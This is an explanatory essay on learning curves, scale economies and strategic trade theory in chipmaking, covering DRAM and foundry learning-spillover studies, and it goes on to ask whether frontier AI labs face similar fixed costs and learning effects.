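# Learning curves and scale economies in chipmaking, and the case for government support of chips and AI

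## Why might steep learning curves and large fixed costs justify government support?

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of silicon with electronic circuits that store and process data in phones, cars, weapons and the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). The cost of each working chip falls steeply as a producer gains experience, an effect known as learning-by-doing. A producer must also pay for a plant before it sells any chips, and *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) puts the price of a new one at about $20 billion.

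In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American firms and came to dominate the manufacture of memory chips. Economists have argued ever since over whether steep learning curves and large fixed costs justify subsidising or protecting domestic chipmakers. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 and similar programmes abroad revived the question, which now extends to developers of AI models. Most of the underlying theory dates from the early 1980s.

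### How experience lowers the cost of a chip

A manufacturer etches circuits into silicon with photographic techniques and chemical baths, then bakes the result. One pass creates thousands of electronic devices and the wires that connect them, but the process tolerates almost no error. Temperature, timing, the density of the solutions, vibration and dust all have to be right, and *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) describes getting them right as a matter of trial and error as much as science. When production of a new design begins, often 95 percent of the chips do not work. As engineers adjust the details run by run, the yield, or share of chips that work, climbs. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that the share of failures can drop from as much as 90 percent to under 10 percent.

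A failed chip costs as much to make as a good one, so the cost of a working chip depends mainly on yield, the share of chips that work. If a batch of 100 chips costs $100 to process, each working chip costs $20 at a yield of 5 percent and $2 at 50 percent. Irwin and Klenow cite an estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80 percent of the cost of a 64K DRAM in 1982. DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is the standard working-memory chip, and its generations are named for their capacity, such as 4K, 16K and 64K.

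Economists usually describe the fall in cost with a learning curve:

unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^β

Cumulative output is everything the producer has made so far, *a* sets the general level of cost, and β is a negative number that sets the steepness. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 2^β, so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^β. A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a β of about −0.32. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 today costs $8 after one doubling, $6.40 after two and $5.12 after three. Each doubling requires twice as many additional chips as the one before. A firm that has made 1 million chips needs another million for the first doubling and 4 million for the third.

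Scale economies also make chips cheaper, by spreading a fixed cost over more of them, even if the firm learns nothing. A $20 billion plant adds $20 to the cost of each chip if it makes 1 billion chips over its life, and $10 if it makes 2 billion. The difference between learning and scale economies matters for policy because a firm's knowledge can spread to its rivals, but its savings from running a full plant cannot.

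### Why a firm may sell below its current cost

Each chip that a firm on a learning curve makes gives it a little experience that lowers the cost of later ones. The relevant cost of one more chip, called the dynamic marginal cost, is therefore today's production cost minus the future savings from that experience. Irwin and Klenow point out that a firm can charge less than its current production cost and still earn a margin over its dynamic marginal cost.

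In 1981 the economist Michael Spence showed that a firm's dynamic marginal cost stays constant over a product cycle and equals the production cost of the last chip, provided the cycle is short enough to ignore interest and the firm knows when it will end. Early chips are expensive to make, but the experience gained from them is valuable because most of the firm's production still lies ahead. As production continues, the cost of making a chip and the value of the experience fall by the same amount, so dynamic marginal cost doesn't change. In the example above, a firm that plans to stop after the third doubling has a dynamic marginal cost of $5.12 from the first day. It therefore makes sense for the firm to sell a chip for $8 when it costs $10 to make, even though its accounts show a loss.

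None of this is a market failure by itself. When the learning stays inside the firm, the firm that bears the early loss also gets the later savings, so it has reason to produce the right amount without help. Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1996), in *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry*, proved this for a market of many small firms over two periods. The firms that stay for both periods lose money in the first and earn it back in the second. A planner who wanted the best outcome for society would choose the same prices, output and number of firms, even when some firms leave after the first period.

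Their proof requires that a firm's production costs rise as it expands within a period, which stops any one firm from taking the whole market. Without rising costs, learning favours large producers. If the learning curve gives the cost of each successive chip, the average chip over the example's whole run costs about $7.55, while the last one costs $5.12. A firm that always priced at its dynamic marginal cost would therefore go bankrupt. Such an industry has room for only a few firms, and they must charge more than marginal cost to survive. The fixed cost of a $20 billion plant has the same effect. This is the starting point of the strategic trade argument, the claim that government support can raise national income in industries with few firms and falling costs.

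### Shifting profits to a home firm

If a world market supports only one or two profitable producers, a country gains when the profits go to its own firm. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed how a subsidy could bring this about. Their model has one home firm and one foreign firm that make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Before the firms choose, the home government commits to a subsidy on every unit exported.

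The subsidy makes it profitable for the home firm to produce more, and the foreign firm, knowing this, produces less. The world price falls, but the home firm sells more units at a price still above their cost, and its profit rises by more than the subsidy. The subsidy itself only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders within one country, so the national gain comes from the foreign firm producing less.

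Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, illustrated the idea with a small invented example. Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe can each build a new aircraft to sell only abroad, but the market has room for only one of them. The table lists Boeing's profit first and Airbus's second. The last column extends the example to an American subsidy of the same size.

| Outcome | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 to produce | Both governments pay 10 |
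|---|---|---|---|
| Both produce | −5, −5 | −5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only Boeing produces | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 110, 0 |
| Only Airbus produces | 0, 100 | 0, 110 | 0, 110 |
| Neither produces | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without subsidies, and with a head start for Boeing, Boeing produces and Airbus stays out. If Europe commits to a subsidy of 10 before Boeing commits to producing, Airbus will produce regardless of what Boeing does. Boeing would then be certain to lose money, so it withdraws. Airbus earns 110, and Europe gains 100 after subtracting the subsidy. If both governments pay the subsidy, both firms produce and each earns 5, but each government has spent 10, so each country is 5 worse off than if neither firm had produced.

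In this all-or-nothing example, America would do better not to match the subsidy and get 0 than to match it and lose 5. In Brander and Spencer's own model, however, each exporting country gains by subsidising even when the other already does. Both therefore subsidise, although together they would be better off if both subsidised less. The importing country benefits from the lower price.

The argument depends on several conditions, which economists began to question almost at once. The industry must earn profits above the normal return, and new firms must be unable to enter and compete those profits away. The government must also commit before the firms do. Krugman (1984), in *The U.S. Response to Foreign Industrial Targeting*, noted that the real Boeing had already violated this assumption by announcing its plans for a 150-seat aircraft first and publicising the view that the market had no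 room for a second maker.

The best policy also depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that if firms set prices instead of quantities, the best policy can be a tax on exports. The tax commits the home firm to a higher price, which encourages the foreign firm to raise its own price, and this benefits the home country. A government that does not know how firms compete therefore cannot tell whether to subsidise or tax exports. A subsidy also draws engineers and capital away from other industries that may have been earning high profits too.

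### Protecting the home market so that firms can export

In the next argument, the government closes its market instead of paying a subsidy. Krugman illustrated this in a 1984 paper with an imaginary product, the digital widget. Each of two countries would buy 6 million widgets if they were free, and 1 million fewer for every dollar added to the price. One firm in each country can develop the widget for $7 million and then produce it at no cost.

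Under free trade both firms enter, the price is $2, and each firm sells 4 million units and makes $1 million after development costs. Consumers in each country gain $8 million, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, so each country is $9 million better off. Now the home government bans imports. If the foreign firm entered, it could sell only in its own market, where it would compete with the home firm's exports. It would sell 2 million units at $2 and lose $3 million, so it never develops the widget. The home firm supplies both countries at $3 and makes $11 million. Home consumers gain only $4.5 million, but the home country's total gain rises from $9 million to $15.5 million.

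The fixed cost here is research, but Krugman noted that a learning curve inside the firm would have the same effect. Krugman (1986), in *Industrial Organization and International Trade*, explained how. Protection gives the home firm more sales at home, which lowers its marginal cost. The foreign firm loses sales, so its marginal cost rises. The home firm can then win customers in the foreign market too, even though it has no protection there, so import protection ends up promoting exports.

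Governments had long defended tariffs for "infant industries" with a similar-sounding argument. In that argument, which usually assumes that firms learn from one another's production, a high-cost industry improves behind a tariff until it no longer needs one. Krugman's version works even if each firm learns only from its own production, and exports can begin immediately. In the widget example, the ban can work without stopping any shipments, because the foreign firm expects it and stays out.

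This policy also backfires if the other country retaliates. If both countries close their markets, each firm sells 3 million widgets at home for $3 and makes a $2 million profit, and each country ends up with $6.5 million instead of $9 million. Leahy (1993) found that a tariff raises exports by encouraging research or new capacity, but that where marginal cost rises with output, the extra home sales displace exports. A tariff was more likely to raise exports in the long run than in the short run. More exports do not necessarily make a country richer, since its consumers may pay for them through higher prices.

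### Correcting for learning that spills over

The remaining argument rests on spillovers, an ordinary market failure, and does not require a foreign rival. A spillover occurs when what one firm learns from production lowers another firm's costs, and the second firm does not fully pay for the benefit. Suppose one more chip costs $10 to make, saves its maker $3 on later chips and saves other firms $2. Its dynamic marginal cost is then $7 for the maker and $5 for the industry. If buyers would pay $6, the chip is worth making, but the firm will not make it. A subsidy of $2 per chip would lower the maker's cost to $5, the same as the industry's.

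The $3 the firm keeps does not justify a subsidy, however steep the learning curve. A government needs to know how much of the learning reaches other firms and whether those firms already pay for it, for example through a licence or a joint venture. It must also compare chips with other industries, since a subsidy takes resources from sectors that may also have spillovers. In 1987 Krugman wrote that nobody really knew whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought outsiders ten cents of benefit or ten dollars.

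Who gains from a subsidy depends on where the knowledge spreads. If it spreads mainly through personal contact, it may stay within one region, and countries compete to host the industry. If foreign firms can learn by taking a chip apart, the subsidy also helps the country's competitors. Even learning that stays within the country may lower chip prices for buyers everywhere. A tariff is a poor remedy in any case because it raises prices for domestic buyers, whereas a production subsidy directly addresses underproduction.

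### A first numerical test: the 16K memory chip

The 16K DRAM was the first chip that Japan exported on a large scale. American firms complained that Japan had closed its own market to them by encouraging its large electronics companies to buy from one another, rather than by imposing formal tariffs. The market shares gave this complaint some support. Baldwin and Krugman estimated that American firms held 88 percent of the American market and about 72 percent of sales in third countries, but under 13 percent in Japan. They had no direct figures and inferred these shares partly from data on integrated circuits of all kinds.

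One model of the 16K chip market between 1978 and 1983 simulates what would have happened if Japan's market had been open. Spence's version of the learning curve did not fit this period because it implies a steady price when demand is steady, while the price of a 16K chip fell from $8.53 in 1978 to $2.06 in 1981. The model instead assumes that each firm commits to a fixed capacity at the start of the cycle. Output from that capacity then grows as the yield improves, and the price falls.

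Baldwin and Krugman's model has six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. The elasticity of demand is 1.8, so a 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about 1.8 percent. The economists had no cost data, so they assumed that firms just broke even and inferred costs from prices. They estimated that American costs were about 6 percent lower at equal output, and that the closure of the Japanese market had the same effect as a tariff of about 26 percent.

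They compared three scenarios. In the first, which reproduces the actual history, the average price is $1.47 in both countries and Japan is a net exporter. In the second, Japan opens its market and no Japanese firm enters. Without protected sales at home, a Japanese firm produces less, so its costs rise and it sells still less, until production is not worth starting. A seventh American firm enters, and the price falls to $1.30 in America and $1.37 in Japan. Welfare, the sum of consumers' gains and firms' profits, rises by about 6 percent in Japan and about 11 percent in America. In the third scenario, each country puts a 100 percent tariff on the other's chips. Firms have smaller markets, so they learn less and their costs are higher. Both countries are worse off than in the actual history, and prices rise more in Japan.

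Protection therefore raised Japan's exports, as Krugman had theorized it could, but still left Japan poorer. That loss depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that firms break even. With no profits to capture, Japan's welfare consists only of what its consumers gain, so any policy that raises the price must reduce it. There was some evidence for the assumption. Krugman had looked in 1984 for foreign industries that had earned high returns after government support and had found none, and Japanese chipmakers had low profits after a price war in 64K chips. But a simulation that assumes zero profits cannot show that a country would fail to benefit from shifting profits to its own firms.

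Baldwin and Krugman were more worried about how the firms in their model behave. With their figures for learning and demand, only two firms could break even under Cournot competition, and the real market had many more. To fit the facts, they had to assume that firms hold back output because each expects its rivals to expand when it does. The strength of this expectation is 1 under Cournot competition. They needed 3.76 for American firms at home and more than 7 for Japanese firms selling in America, values they called "not too plausible". The 26 percent tariff also depends on this account of how firms behave. Baldwin and Krugman could not separate the effect of American firms' own caution in Japan from that of the barriers there, so they assumed that the firms behaved as they did at home and attributed the rest of the gap to protection.

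They also suspected that they had overstated the advantage of size. Yields may improve with time as well as with output, in which case a large firm learns only slightly faster than a small one. Firms may also have made 16K chips at a loss to prepare for the 64K generation, a link the model leaves out. They wrote that the results would be much less striking with weaker scale economies.

The learning rate in Baldwin and Krugman's model does not match its source. They took it from a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress, which put the fall in cost at about 28 percent for each doubling of output. But they entered 0.28 as the elasticity (the β of the learning curve without its minus sign), which corresponds to a fall of only 17.6 percent per doubling (1 − 2^−0.28). A 28 percent fall requires a β of about −0.47. Using that value would have made their difficulty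 worse, since by their own formula Cournot competition would then support barely more than one firm. The 17.6 percent rate may be closer to the truth anyway, as Irwin and Klenow later estimated an average of 20 percent for DRAMs.

Baldwin and Krugman's simulation has no bearing on the spillover argument, because it treats all learning within a chip generation as internal to the firm. They reasoned that fine manufacturing details are easy to keep secret. They acknowledged that the larger question was whether chip production benefits the rest of a country's economy, but set it aside as too hard to measure. Eight years later, Irwin and Klenow still described the evidence on learning spillovers in the industry as nonexistent.

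## What have studies of chipmaking found about who learns from whom?

The 28 percent learning rate that Baldwin and Krugman took from a government report was the usual figure for chipmaking until the 1990s. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce, which compared average prices with the total output of integrated circuits between 1964 and 1975. Because industry totals cannot show whether a firm learned from its own production or from its rivals', Irwin and Klenow used records of individual firms.

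### Measuring experience without data on costs

Dataquest, a consulting firm, recorded the quarterly shipments of 32 DRAM makers from 1974 to 1992, along with the average price of each type of chip. The data cover seven generations, from the 4K chip to the 16M chip, which holds about 4,000 times as much data. Counting a 5-volt version of the 16K chip separately makes eight types, each made by an average of 18 firms.

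The records contain no costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices. They assumed Cournot competition, in which firms sell at the same price and the firms with lower costs have larger market shares:

dynamic marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is the elasticity of demand, a value within the range of earlier estimates. At a price of $10, a firm with 18 percent of the market has an inferred cost of $9. The next step was to estimate how this cost fell as the firm gained experience, which they defined as

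experience = own output + α × (output of other firms in the same country) + γ × (output of firms abroad)

Each output is cumulative and covers one chip generation. The weight α measures how much a firm learns from a chip made by another firm in its country, compared with one of its own, and γ does the same for chips made by foreign firms. If both are 0, a firm learns only from its own production. If α is 1 and γ is 0, firms share everything they learn within a country and nothing across borders. If both are 1, a firm learns as much from any chip in the world as from its own.

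### What DRAM makers learned from one another

Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20 percent, with a range from 14 percent for the 5-volt 16K chip to 29 percent for the original 16K. On average, a firm learned 28 percent as much from a chip made by another domestic firm as from one of its own, and 32 percent as much from a chip made by a foreign firm. The rival's country made no clear difference. In all eight cases, they could reject the hypotheses that learning stays entirely within the firm or entirely within the country. In six, they could also reject the hypothesis that it is fully shared worldwide.

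Suppose a firm has made 10 of the 100 chips produced so far. It gets 10 units of experience from its own chips and about 27 from the 90 made by other firms. Most of its experience comes from other firms, but it learns about three times as much from making one more chip as it does when a rival makes one more. The firm therefore has a strong incentive to produce and learn for itself.

The spillover can still be large for the industry as a whole, because every rival learns from the same chip. If 18 firms are the same size, a chip that saves its maker $1 in future costs saves each of the other 17 about 30 cents, or $5.10 in total. If six of the firms, including the maker, are in the country that subsidises the chip, firms there save $2.50, including the maker's $1, and foreign firms save $3.60. The spillover could therefore justify a subsidy for the world as a whole but give a single country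 much less reason to pay for one. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the spillover provided no clear case for favouring domestic firms over foreign ones.

They declined to recommend a policy. Their weights show that knowledge moves between firms, but not whether it moves through exchanges that already reward the firm that produced it, such as joint ventures or trades of information between engineers. They tested whether joint venture partners learned more from each other than other firms did, but the results were too imprecise to tell.

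A large firm captures more of the industry's learning, so it has more reason to expand output, but it also has more power to raise prices by restricting output. A government that doesn't know which effect is stronger cannot tell whether to encourage new firms to enter.

### Whether Japanese firms learned differently

Irwin and Klenow found little support for the claims, made by some American observers in the 1980s, that Japanese firms moved down the learning curve faster or that they absorbed American knowledge while keeping their own secret. They could not distinguish the Japanese learning rate from that of other firms in seven of eight cases, and in the eighth, the 1M chip, the rates differed by only one percentage point (17.7 percent against 16.7). Japanese firms did not start with lower costs either. The data were inconsistent with a one-way flow of knowledge to Japan in six cases and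 consistent with an equal exchange in all eight.

The data were not sufficient to determine whether Japanese firms learned more from each other than firms in other countries did. The Japanese government had sponsored joint research to spread knowledge among domestic firms. So although the study weakens the claim that Japanese firms had a special ability to learn, it does not show that this research failed.

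### Whether experience carries over to the next chip

A temporary subsidy could have lasting effects if experience with one generation of chips lowers the cost of the next. The American industry's trade association claimed in 1983 that DRAMs helped firms cut costs in nearly all their other product lines. To test for carryover between DRAM generations, Irwin and Klenow added output of the previous generation to their measure of experience. Adding it made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. When the 64K chip succeeded the 16K, seven new firms entered the market and five left, which also suggests that earlier experience was not essential. Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from supporting the industry might be short-lived, since a product cycle lasted only three to five years.

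The count of two in seven overstates the evidence against carryover. For the step from 16K to 64K, the estimated weight on earlier experience was 0.31, close to the 0.36 for the step from 4K to 16K, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The test also covered only DRAMs, so it provides no evidence on the trade association's claim about other products.

Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found instead that carryover was "pervasive" in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. This could explain why Intel led that market for several generations. Gruber agreed that most learning was internal and that firms learned about equally from domestic and foreign rivals, but found some signs that Japanese firms learned faster. Persistent leadership gives a government more reason to help a firm enter early, though Intel's lead could also have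 come from some other strength it kept across generations.

Later work suggests learning carries over from one generation to the next but fades quickly. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that firms with experience in one process generation were more likely to adopt the next, but found no such link for experience in older generations. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, estimated that each doubling of a firm's output of 64K chips lowered its cost of making 256K chips by 12.7 percent, with no benefit beyond one generation. Irwin and Klenow had found no carryover between the same two chips. Siebert's estimate is only weakly significant, so neither result is conclusive.

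### How far the DRAM estimates can be trusted

The average learning rate is more dependable than the spillover weights. Irwin and Klenow first used a method that allowed for firms' expectations of future savings. It also gave an average learning rate of 20 percent, but its spillover estimates were imprecise. For the 256K chip, the estimated spillover weight α was 2.3 with a standard error of 3.2, so the true value could have been zero or well above one.

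They obtained the more precise weights by assuming that dynamic marginal cost, rather than current production cost, falls along the learning curve. They noted that if this assumption is wrong, the method understates learning and overstates spillovers. This concern is serious because dynamic marginal cost does not fall at all in Spence's model.

The weights on rivals' output also depend on the assumed elasticity of demand. When Irwin and Klenow lowered the elasticity from 1.8 to 1.4, the weights fell to about 0.2, and when they raised it to 2.2, the weights rose to almost 0.4. The average learning rate barely changed. Across this range, a firm learns about 2.5 to 5 times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one.

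The estimated learning rates for individual chips, however, are unstable. Cumulative output rises over time, so a fall in cost that comes from better equipment can look like learning. When the estimates allowed for a steady change in cost over time, the average learning rate fell only slightly, to 18 percent, but the rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18.4 percent to 1.3 percent and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 18.7 percent to 31.5 percent.

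Inferring cost from price also makes anything that leads firms to restrict output look like a higher cost. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to encourage its chipmakers to cut production. In Irwin and Klenow's estimates, the agreement appears as a 25 percent increase in Japanese costs for 64K and 256K chips, although the firms had not become worse at making them. The method also assumes Cournot competition, which Baldwin and Krugman could not reconcile with the number of firms making 16K chips.

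Siebert's two studies of DRAMs show how much such assumptions matter. A firm that sells more 256K chips loses some sales of its own 64K and 1M chips, so it has a reason to limit its 256K sales. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects over the Life Cycle* (Siebert 2002) found that accounting for this lowered the estimated learning rate for the 64K chip from 51 percent to 28 percent. In Siebert's 2010 study, doing so raised the estimated rate for the 256K chip from 11.7 percent to 20.9 percent.

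The earlier study estimated how strongly firms competed, while the later one assumed Cournot competition and allowed for carryover. Any of these changes, or the difference between the two chips, could explain the reversal. Counting a firm's other products affects the estimate, but not in a consistent direction. Neither study found that firms learned from rivals making the same generation of chip, which also casts some doubt on the spillovers Irwin and Klenow found.

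Dataquest's figures leave out IBM and other companies that made DRAMs only for their own use, so they miss whatever those companies learned or taught others. They also do not separate a firm's plants, so they cannot show what one plant learned from another. IBM engineers reported that their American and German plants quickly shared improvements in yield, but a study of Japanese chipmakers described learning as only partly transferable between plants.

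Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improve through deliberate work by engineers rather than automatically with volume, so cumulative output may not be the direct cause of learning. Companies lost some knowledge when they moved a new process from the development site to the factory, but they did better when the two sites were close together and used the same equipment. New processes also slowed learning on existing ones by drawing engineers away. A subsidy that pays only for more output may therefore produce less learning than the learning curve predicts if skilled engineers are scarce.

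### Learning across borders in modern foundries

The DRAM studies describe companies that designed and made their own chips. Today about 90 percent of semiconductor firms are "fabless", meaning they design chips and order them from foundries. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies these orders from 2004 to 2019, using 17,089 survey responses from buyers. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) made for fabless firms. The study leaves out memory chips.

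Goldberg and colleagues also inferred costs from prices and built on Irwin and Klenow's measure of experience. They defined a technology by the size of the wafer and the width of the lines on the chip. Three versions of the model count progressively more experience:

| Experience counted | Learning rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
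| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The rate rises because a foundry that starts with knowledge from elsewhere goes through fewer doublings of experience for the same fall in cost. Suppose a foundry's output grows from 1 unit to 8 while its cost falls by 20 percent. If only its own output counts, its experience doubles three times, which implies a learning rate of about 7 percent. If it also starts with 7 units of experience from abroad, its total experience grows from 8 units to 15, which is less than one doubling and implies a learning rate of about 22 percent.

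In the full model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. A foundry with 10 percent of the world's output of a technology would gain 10 units of experience from its own wafers and about 12 from foreign ones. A foundry with 56 percent, which is Taiwan's share of all the wafers in the sample, would gain 56 units from its own wafers and about 6 from foreign ones. Followers therefore benefit much more from spillovers than the leader does.

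The evidence for these spillovers comes mainly from the prices foundries charge when they enter a market. Chinese foundries began selling 90-nanometre chips at lower prices than the earlier producers in Taiwan and Japan, and their prices then fell more slowly. In the model, part of the low starting price comes from knowledge gained from the earlier producers. If the Chinese foundries could learn only from their own output, the slow decline would suggest that they learned little.

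Low entry prices could have other causes. Poor quality seems unlikely, since buyers reported higher yields from Chinese foundries than from Taiwanese ones, although China mostly made older types of chip. The model accounts for wage differences and constant subsidies, but it cannot rule out that governments lowered entry prices by subsidizing only the early years of production. Goldberg and colleagues respond that followers in several other countries also entered at low prices. But they report that every country active in the industry uses subsidies, so early subsidies could still explain the low prices.

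The survey identifies the country where a foundry operates but not the company, so the model treats each country as a single firm. This is a reasonable approximation for Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC dominates, but it counts learning between firms in the same country as learning within one firm, which may exaggerate how much foundries learn from their own experience. The opposite error occurs when a company has plants in two countries, because the model counts knowledge moved between them as an international spillover. The study therefore cannot test Irwin and Klenow's finding that knowledge spreads as easily between countries as within them.

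| | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | DRAMs, 1974–92 | Foundry chips other than memory, 2004–19 |
| Producers | 32 firms | One per country |
| Learning rate | 20% on average | 22.3% |
| Value of a foreign unit (own unit = 1) | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Value of another domestic firm's unit | 0.28 | Not measured |
| Carryover | In two of seven cases | A unit of the foundry's other technologies counts as 0.18 |

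The similarity between the learning rates is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the newer estimate changed between versions of the paper. The October 2025 version of *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues 2025) reported a rate of 44 percent for the full model, with a confidence interval of 21 to 60 percent. It gave foreign output a weight of only 0.05, meaning that a foundry learned 20 times as much from making a wafer itself as from one made abroad. In the version four months later, the ratio was seven. Both versions found that foreign experience matters and that counting it raises the estimated learning rate, and these findings are more secure than the exact numbers.

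The foundry study also offers some support for the theory that firms accept lower profits now to learn. Goldberg and colleagues calculated that if foundries ignored future savings when setting prices, the typical price would be about 9 percent higher in Taiwan and 2 percent higher in Japan. These figures come from their model, but TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has described a similar practice. In an interview they quote, he recalled cutting chip prices every quarter in an earlier job, even when the market did not require it, to gain market share.

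Goldberg and colleagues do not yet know how knowledge travels between countries, but it probably passes through suppliers and customers. TSMC, for example, works with the Dutch company ASML to improve the machines that print circuits onto wafers, and ASML can use what it learns in its work with other foundries. Fabless firms may also carry knowledge from one foundry to the next. Companies also license technology, form joint ventures and hire engineers from abroad. Many of these exchanges are deliberate and some are paid for, so the estimated spillover may overstate the market failure. Firms can also withhold technology from particular countries, which would keep more of a subsidy's benefit at home. In February 2026 the economists were still simulating what happens when two countries subsidise their foundries at once.

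## Do frontier AI models have the same learning curves and scale economies?

Labs that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, also spend heavily before they sell anything. It is much harder to tell whether their costs fall with experience, as chipmakers' costs do. Searches found no econometric estimate of a learning rate for AI labs, or of spillovers between them. The comparison therefore relies on prices, test scores and accounts of how labs build their models.

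### Large fixed costs, but a real cost for every answer

A lab's main fixed costs are research, experiments and training (the computation that sets a model's parameters). In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, it rises about 14-fold in three years.

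Spending on data centres is larger still. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and a March 2026 forecast put the 2026 total at $660 billion. These figures overstate the fixed cost of developing models, because the data centres also serve users and run other cloud services.

A lab probably cannot reach the frontier without this kind of spending. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training computation accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88 percent at the end, when the top model used nearly 5,000 times as much. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a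 problem at length before answering and have since taken the lead. It also relies on outside estimates of the computation used to train some proprietary models, but dropping those models did not change the pattern.

Serving users also costs money, because chips must compute every token, the small piece of text by which providers measure usage. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of running the newest frontier models on standard tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. When chips are scarce, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe them in 2026, a lab that wants to serve more users may have to pay a higher price for computing power. Its marginal cost then rises with output, which works against scale economies.

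Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and serves 10^15 tokens (a million billion) over its life. Development adds $5 to the cost of each million tokens, or $1.25 if the model serves four times as many. If chips and electricity cost another $2 per million tokens, the higher volume cuts the average cost from $7 to $3.25, even if the lab learns nothing from the added production.

These volumes are realistic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March. At OpenAI's rate, a model would serve 10^15 tokens in 50 days and 4 × 10^15 in 200 days. The cost per token therefore depends heavily on how long customers keep using a model before they move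 to a better one.

Labs must also pay the fixed cost again for each new model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic expected its first operating profit, about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but expected to return to losses later that year.

Hardware may be another recurring cost. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six. The one-to-three-year estimate looks too short, because Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips, introduced in 2022, were still rising in 2026.

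### What would count as experience for a lab?

A chipmaker's experience can be measured by how many chips it has made, but an AI lab produces both models and tokens, and it does not learn how to train a better model just by serving more tokens. It could learn from its users' data or its past training runs, and it can use its existing models to help build new ones.

User data is the closest equivalent to a chipmaker's experience, because it grows with sales. Users correct, accept or reject a model's answers, and the lab can train on their reactions. The usual precedent is Google's search engine, where more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. If the effect is strong in AI, a lab has the same reason as a chipmaker to sell below its current cost.

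Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that usage data gives AI labs a strong advantage, because the most useful data usually stays on business customers' own servers and their contracts usually bar labs from training on it. They also see a much smaller gap in scale between frontier labs and open-weight models than between Google and Microsoft in search, where Google had far more searches to learn from. They accept that coding may be an exception. One plausible reason is that labs supply some of the tools programmers work in, and a test can quickly show whether a program runs.

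Their argument about contracts does not apply to people who use chatbots privately. Their argument about scale also has a weakness, because the developer of an open-weight model may see little of how people use it. When Fireworks runs such a model, the usage data stays with Fireworks and its customers. The developer could therefore learn much less than the developer of a proprietary model that serves as many tokens.

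Low prices would not settle the question, since a lab might also sell at a loss to lock in customers. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that businesses need months of engineering work to build a model into their systems, so they are reluctant to leave. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that changing provider can be as simple as editing a setting. Some customers do switch easily. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that many companies run several models at once, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by using cheaper Chinese models by default.

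Labs also gain know-how from training models. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, got 2.3 times as much performance from its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Some developers have methods or resources that others lack, but the study does not show that they acquired them through experience. The differences also reflect better data and training on other models' outputs.

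Efficiency varies widely even among models from the same lab. After controlling for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing power 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. This looks very different from the steady rise in yield at a chip plant, though some of the variation comes from models designed for different purposes.

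AI labs may learn most from experiments that never reach a customer. Goujon and colleagues point out that a lab short of computing power can run fewer experiments, so its researchers have fewer chances to develop. If labs do learn most from experiments, a subsidy for using AI would produce less learning than one for research.

### Why falling prices do not measure learning

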